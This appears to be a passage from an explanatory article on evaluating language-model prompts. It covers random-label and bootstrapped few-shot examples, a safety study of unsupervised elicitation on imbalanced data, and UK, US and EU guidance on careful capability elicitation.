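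For the housing association, the main score should be the best prompt's score on fresh data, because staff will use one fixed prompt. For a public chatbot, the evaluator should report the median and a low percentile across prompts. In both cases the evaluator should also publish the score and label shares for each prompt, so that readers with another purpose can work out the figure they need.

### Prompting without trusted labels

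Sometimes no one has reliable labels, because labelling is expensive or people can't judge the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues tested two simple ways of improving prompts in that situation, using base Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the tasks asked whether a proposed answer was true or false.

An evaluator can give the examples in a prompt random labels. With four such examples, accuracy rose by about 10 points on mathematics problems and 13 points on questions about common misconceptions, compared with prompts without examples. On a third dataset, a single randomly labelled example gave accuracy within a point of that from correctly labelled examples. On a fourth, random labels made the model clearly worse.

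The other way is bootstrapping. The model labels some inputs without examples, and these labeled inputs become the examples in prompts with eight examples each. The model then uses those prompts to label inputs again, and the results become the examples in prompts with up to 128 examples. On the mathematics problems, accuracy never exceeded about 61 percent with random labels but reached 68 percent with correct ones. Bootstrapping closed part of that gap, but only after at least two rounds.

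Bootstrapping could make the model's bias worse when the first predictions are constant. If the model calls every request "routine", the next prompt will contain eight "routine" examples. Starting from random labels avoids this, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that this choice made little difference to the final accuracy. An evaluator who has label probabilities could also take half of the examples from the requests with the highest log-odds for "urgent" and half from those with the lowest.

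All of these tests used roughly balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated them under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, including on the task of telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the unlabelled examples were safe, no method that relied on them exceeded an AUC of 0.75. A probe trained on an easy, separately labelled task reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that results on this task were already low with balanced data, partly because the methods picked up features such as the length of the answer.

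The methods also tended to find the most prominent distinction in the texts. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Checking how often each label was predicted would not reveal this error, because the predictions could be perfectly balanced. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed without correct labels to check against.

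Even a few trusted labels are worth some effort, but a random sample may contain no examples of a rare class. If only 1 percent of repair requests were urgent, a random sample of 100 would contain no urgent requests 37 percent of the time. Staff would do better to label both a random sample and some of the requests the model ranks as most urgent, and to keep the two groups separate when estimating accuracy.

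### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies now recommend careful elicitation, mostly because they worry about underestimating dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents elicitation as a way to avoid that mistake. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has drafted practices for automated benchmark tests and invited comments until March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in this field as "only beginning to emerge". Both it and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describe adoption as voluntary.

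The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and comes closer to the procedure above. It asks evaluators to record every change to a prompt, with the reason and the effect on the results. It also asks them to compare automatic scoring with human judgement on a representative sample, which would catch a parser that turns varied answers into one label. These recommendations are for outside testers and are voluntary.

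The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has firmer wording. According to the Network, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test whose score reflects a bad prompt instead of the model's ability arguably lacks internal validity. But none of these requirements specifies a particular check, such as counting predicted labels or comparing a score with a constant baseline. The Code also applies to companies that develop general-purpose models, so it would not oblige a housing association to check its classifier.
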